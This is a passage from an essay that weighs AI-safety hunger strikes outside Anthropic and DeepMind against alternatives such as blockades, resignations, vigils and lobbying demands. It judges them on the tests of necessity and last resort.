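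An interview from before September 2025 in which someone asked Hassabis the same question would also help. If he dodged it then, something later changed his mind or made him more willing to speak, and that could have been the strike. If he said yes then too, the strike probably made no difference to his answer. An internal DeepMind email about how to respond to the strikers would be even better evidence. Neither has come to light, and the timing of his answer is not enough to show that the strike influenced it.

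Hassabis was talking about slowing down that week anyway. He told Semafor that shortages of parts such as memory chips were limiting how fast AI could grow, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). In a conversation with Hassabis published by the World Economic Forum, Amodei accepted that people might destroy themselves with AI, but said they could deal with the risk if they all worked together. Reichstadter, not Trazzi, had fasted outside Amodei's office.

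### A demand met or overtaken by events

In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in AI development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. A year earlier Reichstadter had asked Amodei to do everything in his power to stop the race. Amodei's call came about eleven months after Reichstadter ended his hunger strike, but that sequence alone doesn't show that the strike influenced him.

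The list of people who agreed is a reason to doubt that hunger strikes made the difference. None of the five strikers had fasted outside OpenAI or xAI, yet the heads of both moved in the same direction as Amodei and Hassabis. If the strikes had been decisive, one would expect the two companies that had them to move first or furthest. Amodei did make the call, which fits the theory, but he had been warning about AI for years. A simpler explanation is that all four men were watching AI systems get much better at AI research. Protest could still have played some part, since the rally in March had gone to OpenAI and xAI as well, but that would support marches at least as much as fasting.

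A target meets a demand when it does what the protester asked, and the protest deserves credit if the target would not have done so otherwise. Events overtake a demand when circumstances change so much that the target does something similar for its own reasons, or that the demand no longer matters. Scholz met the demand for a conversation in 2021. He had turned down a public one for weeks and agreed the day before the vote, while two people were refusing water, so the protest clearly influenced his decision. The Elbit contract is an example of an event that protesters welcome but can't easily take credit for.

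Amodei's call is closer to the contract. It also fell short of what Reichstadter wanted, because Amodei still opposed a general pause and Anthropic kept building stronger models. Because Reichstadter's demand had not been met, Callender still had reason to begin a new strike outside Anthropic two months later, demanding that the company stop AI from improving itself.

It is harder to tell whether the strike produced Hassabis's answer. He publicly said something very close to what Trazzi had asked him to say. But he said it months late, in reply to a journalist, and attached a condition that made it easier to say. He also said he had thought so all along. The evidence so far better supports the view that Trazzi correctly guessed what Hassabis would be willing to say than the view that the hunger strike made him say it.

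Trazzi was roughly right when he told a critic that his demand was reasonable and that DeepMind might well accept something like it. But a demand that the target already half agrees with may not need a hunger strike, and in this case a journalist got the answer in a few seconds by asking for it.

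## Whether a less harmful protest would do as much

Chang's question to Hassabis at Davos harmed nobody. If Trazzi could have got the same answer by persuading a journalist to ask the question, his fast fails the test of necessity, even if it did more good than harm and coerced nobody.

### What "last resort" requires

People often say that a hunger strike should be a last resort. More sensibly, this means that no less harmful option available to the striker is as likely to succeed. A striker need not have tried a petition himself if other people's petitions give him good reason to think that his would fail. If the standard required him to try everything else first, nobody could meet it, because he could always write another letter. Philosophers who discuss war face the same problem, since a government can always propose another round of talks.

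Critics who name a less harmful protest that the striker hasn't tried also need to show that it might have worked. Defenders who list everything he tried without success haven't shown that a fast would get an answer. A company that ignored ten letters might also ignore a fast, and in that case another letter would be better because it hurts nobody.

The necessity defence involves a similar test. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, it excuses illegal conduct done to prevent a more serious harm. In California, the defendant must also have had no adequate legal alternative. A man fasting on a public pavement breaks no law, so he doesn't have to prove this to a jury, but anyone judging his protest can still ask whether he had an adequate alternative.

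### What the strikers had already tried

Reichstadter had tried the most alternatives to a hunger strike. UnHerd (2026) reports that in June 2022, two months after his climate fast, he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He and other members of Stop AI later blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. By September 2025, he had good reason to think that blockades would not stop an AI company.

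Reichstadter seems not to have asked Amodei for a meeting before he stopped eating. He delivered his letter on the first day of the fast, so he never found out whether a letter alone would have got a reply. It probably wouldn't have, since Gazetteer SF reports that Amodei did not respond in 30 days. That helps excuse Reichstadter for not waiting longer before he fasted, but it also means the fast was no better than a letter at getting a reply.

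Trazzi had more alternatives to fasting than Shadrach did. Trazzi knew researchers, had an audience and could make films, and one of Hassabis's colleagues was willing to pass on a letter. Shadrach could not easily travel to the companies' offices. He could still publish his arguments without fasting, but he hoped the fast would bring them more viewers.

Callender had protested outside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he began his fast four days after a large demonstration at the same building. Four days is too short to conclude that a demonstration has failed. But he could reasonably point to the March 2026 rally, which had not stopped Anthropic either.

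### Courting arrest

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. KQED reports that Reichstadter fastened the chain and that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday. The police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. They refused, and the police cut the chain.

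Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science for more than 40 years, was the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. In 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge then dismissed one, interfering with a business, over free-speech concerns. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying fines and fees.

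The offer to let the protesters move to the pavement makes a necessity defence harder, because they could have protested legally a few feet away. But a protest there would probably have attracted much less attention. When Kaufmyn and about 20 supporters held a press conference at City Hall before the trial, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Once she was in jail, Democracy Now! broadcast her warning on its national programme, and the MIT professor Max Tegmark complained that a 69-year-old was in jail while AI executives were free. Holdo (2026) reports in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that some people already expect her name to appear in history exams.

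She was the first person a court sentenced to jail for an anti-AI protest, though headlines such as IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for one. San Francisco had already held Reichstadter without bond in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

A weekend blockade might be less harmful than a long fast, even though only the blockade is a crime. Closing the doors of an empty office inconveniences few people, and a week in jail is probably less dangerous than 30 days without food. But a blockade is a slow way to get attention, while a fast can bring reporters within days. Kaufmyn went to jail almost eighteen months after the sit-in, and she had told reporters that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

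A protester who breaks the law also can't choose the punishment. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment and called for authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. If the judge had given Kaufmyn a small fine, far fewer people might have heard of her. The District Attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to get what they want. A hunger striker has more control, since he can stop on any day.

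Blockades on working days put more of the burden on other people. More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and police arrested at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that officers then formed a wall around the entrance. The protesters risked their liberty, but people who wanted to use the doors had not agreed to be blocked. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a similar case in August, when police arrested 13 students after a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office.

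Blockades may also frighten staff. OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025 because of threats that the authorities believed came from a Stop AI co-founder, who then left the group. The group had warned that he might try to get a weapon. After that, an employee could not easily know whether protesters blocking the door were peaceful, while a hunger striker sitting beside the entrance is easier to walk past.

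### Resigning

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let its former employees keep their shares. Jacob Coxon also gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

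Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from pushing up Anthropic's valuation. This partly answers the suspicion that frightening talk about AI is a form of advertising, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Those shares would probably lose value if people took his warning seriously and slowed AI down, so he was arguing against his own interests.

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues who publicly backed him, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Another, the safety researcher Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. None of the hunger strikes has drawn a comparable response.

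Resignation harms others very little, apart from the colleagues who have to take over the work. For an AI company employee who wants to warn the public, it is probably a better choice than fasting. But Reichstadter and Callender did not work at Anthropic and could not resign from it, so the success of a researcher's resignation does not show that their fasts were unnecessary.

Employees should also consider milder steps than resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. They kept their jobs, so those who worry about safety can still influence what their companies do.

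### Standing outside without fasting

The most obvious alternative to a hunger strike is to sit in the same place with the same sign and eat normally. There is no good example of a long vigil like this outside an AI company, but the protests at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI come fairly close. The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and protesters came to the courthouse every day, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They chanted and waved signs that criticised both sides.

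On the day of the verdict, Ruwitch (2026) counted about half a dozen protesters behind the lawyers who were talking to reporters. Standing near the cameras was sensible, but the reporters had come to cover Musk. A vigil outside Anthropic on an ordinary day would have to attract its own press. A hunger strike does that more easily because the striker's condition changes and readers wonder what will happen to him.

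The table compares these protests. It treats the harms as they fell in each case, and another blockade or vigil could turn out differently.

| Protest | Cost to self | Cost to others | Reversibility | What it tells the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter's 30-day fast, 2025 | Weeks of hunger and some risk of lasting injury | Worry for relatives; possible work for medics and security staff | He could stop at any time, but some damage from a long fast may be permanent | He sincerely fears AI |
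| Kaufmyn's blockade and trial, 2025–26 | A trial, seven days in jail and 128 hours of service | Police and court time; little lost access because the office was closed | The jail term ends, but a conviction can follow her for years | She will accept punishment for her beliefs |
| Blocking Anthropic's doors, November 2026 | Arrest and possible prosecution | Lost access on a working day; police time | The doors reopen quickly; charges take longer to resolve | Some opponents are willing to break the law |
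| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | His job and his Anthropic shares | Extra work for colleagues | He can find another job but not recover the shares | Somebody who worked inside the company is worried |
| The courthouse protests in Oakland, 2026 | Up to three weeks of spare time | Some noise | Nothing to reverse except the lost time | A few people care enough to keep coming |

### Whether a shorter fast or a vigil would have been enough

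A vigil can be the better choice even if it does somewhat less good than a fast. In the invented figures used earlier, a 30-day fast did 700 more points of harm to the protester than a 30-day vigil, and 120 more to other people. If harm to the protester counts for half, the fast has to do at least 470 more points of good than the vigil to make up for this.

If the fast would do 500 points of good, the vigil is better as long as it does more than 30, or 6% as much. If the fast would do 5,000 points of good, the vigil has to do more than 4,530, or about 91% as much. So people who expect a protest to achieve a modest amount should nearly always prefer the vigil. People who think it could slightly reduce the chance of extinction will care almost entirely about which one works better, and a small advantage for the fast will persuade them.

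Some evidence suggests that a fast gets most of its publicity in the first week. Trazzi fasted for only seven days and still got wide coverage, and Ferreira, TechSpot and Davis all wrote about Callender within his first week. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days and stopped because, he later said, his "body was beginning to shut down". His last two weeks were probably the most harmful, and they did not get him a reply from Amodei.

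This doesn't prove that he could have announced a one-week fast and done as well. Reporters may come on day three because they think the fast could last 40 days, and Ferreira's headline was about that possibility. Reporters came even though Sheremet had announced a limit, but he was sitting beside Trazzi, who had set none. Sky Parker's four-day fast made the news as part of Callender's story, so nobody knows how much attention it would have got alone.

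A daily vigil could keep some of the fast's features. The protester could put up a sign counting the days, invite employees to talk every afternoon and publish a short note each evening. Several people could take turns, which would let the vigil last for months. Journalists would find the vigil dull, but it might be better for conversations with employees, who might find it easier to stop beside someone who isn't visibly ill.

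Comparing one fast with one vigil would not settle which works better. Lichtenberg shows how much the reach of similar announcements can vary. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma gave a warning similar to Coxon's when he left Anthropic in February 2026, but his announcement got about a million views, less than a hundredth as many as Coxon's. Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks that public anger about data centres had made people readier to listen by September, and that luck can also start a cascade in which people repeat a claim because others are repeating it. If such similar acts can differ a hundredfold in reach, one successful fast is very weak evidence about how well fasting works in general.

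A better test would have groups in 20 cities each plan a three-day vigil, then draw lots to decide which ten groups fast. Each group could count the news reports, conversations with employees and new volunteers that followed. This would be safe enough if the fasters were healthy adults with medical advice, and it would show whether short fasts add anything. It could not show what a fourth week of fasting adds, and nobody should run an experiment to test that.

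For longer fasts, if Callender published how many press requests and employee visits he got each day, others could see whether the numbers rose or fell after the second week. If he later returned to the same spot for a month with the same demand but ate normally, the comparison would help show how much the fasting itself mattered, although the novelty would have worn off. Employees could also say what made them stop to talk.

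### Whether strikers would do more good well fed and working

Trazzi's acquaintance thought Trazzi could do more good in other ways, which is easy to believe given his skills. A person on hunger strike tires easily, struggles to concentrate, and needs time to recover afterwards. The fast may have helped Trazzi make his documentary and organise the March 2026 rally, but he couldn't have done either very well while he was fasting outside an office and fainting.

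The usual reply is that very few people are willing to go on hunger strike, so each person who does adds more. This has some merit, because thousands of people already research AI safety or write about AI policy, and one more may make little difference. If hardly anyone has made a serious personal sacrifice in a public protest, the first people to do so might change how others see the danger.

Rarity alone doesn't make an act useful, though, since an act can be rare and still do nothing for the movement. The reply depends on hunger strikes having an effect that other protests lack, which is the point in dispute. It also becomes weaker with every new striker, so it supports Reichstadter, who went first, much better than it supports Callender, who was at least the fifth.

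What the striker would otherwise be doing also matters. Trazzi gave up time he could have spent on films, though the fast also got him interviews. Reichstadter's likely alternative was another blockade, which would have harmed other people more. Callender already partly accepts this argument, since he would stop if he found a better use for his time. He should probably ask himself every few days whether there is one, and also ask a friend who isn't fasting.

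Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies, and that the movement should join people worried about their jobs, their children or a data centre next door. Strikers could spend their time on this kind of organising instead, some of which has had large results without a hunger strike. According to Lichtenberg, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

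Those campaigners mostly had other aims, such as keeping electricity bills down, and a company can build its data centre somewhere else. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would drop its concern about extinction and waste the credibility of experts. A hunger striker at least keeps attention on the demand he chose. But the figures make it hard to claim that fasting is the only thing left for an ordinary person to do, and nearly anyone who could survive a month without food could spend a month knocking on doors instead.

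### Asking the company for something else

A striker might also achieve more with the same hunger strike by changing his demand. The AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin suggested that strikers ask companies to call for government action. An executive who fears falling behind could agree to this without stopping AI development before rivals do, and a law would bind rivals who had promised nothing. Reichstadter already did this in part when he demanded that Anthropic work for international negotiations.

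Callender's condition that Anthropic spend 80% of its money on lobbying is an extreme version of the same idea. A smaller request would be harder to refuse. He could ask Amodei to publish the text of a law that would stop recursive self-improvement at every company, and to testify for it. The government might still do nothing. The request would have to name the law and the date, because a company could otherwise make a vague call for regulation to improve its image.

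Adopting Samin's demand would probably improve a hunger strike, but it would also make the fast harder to defend as necessary. Employees, investors and customers can all ask a company to support a law, and journalists can ask its chief executive why he won't. A striker who makes this demand should let them try first.
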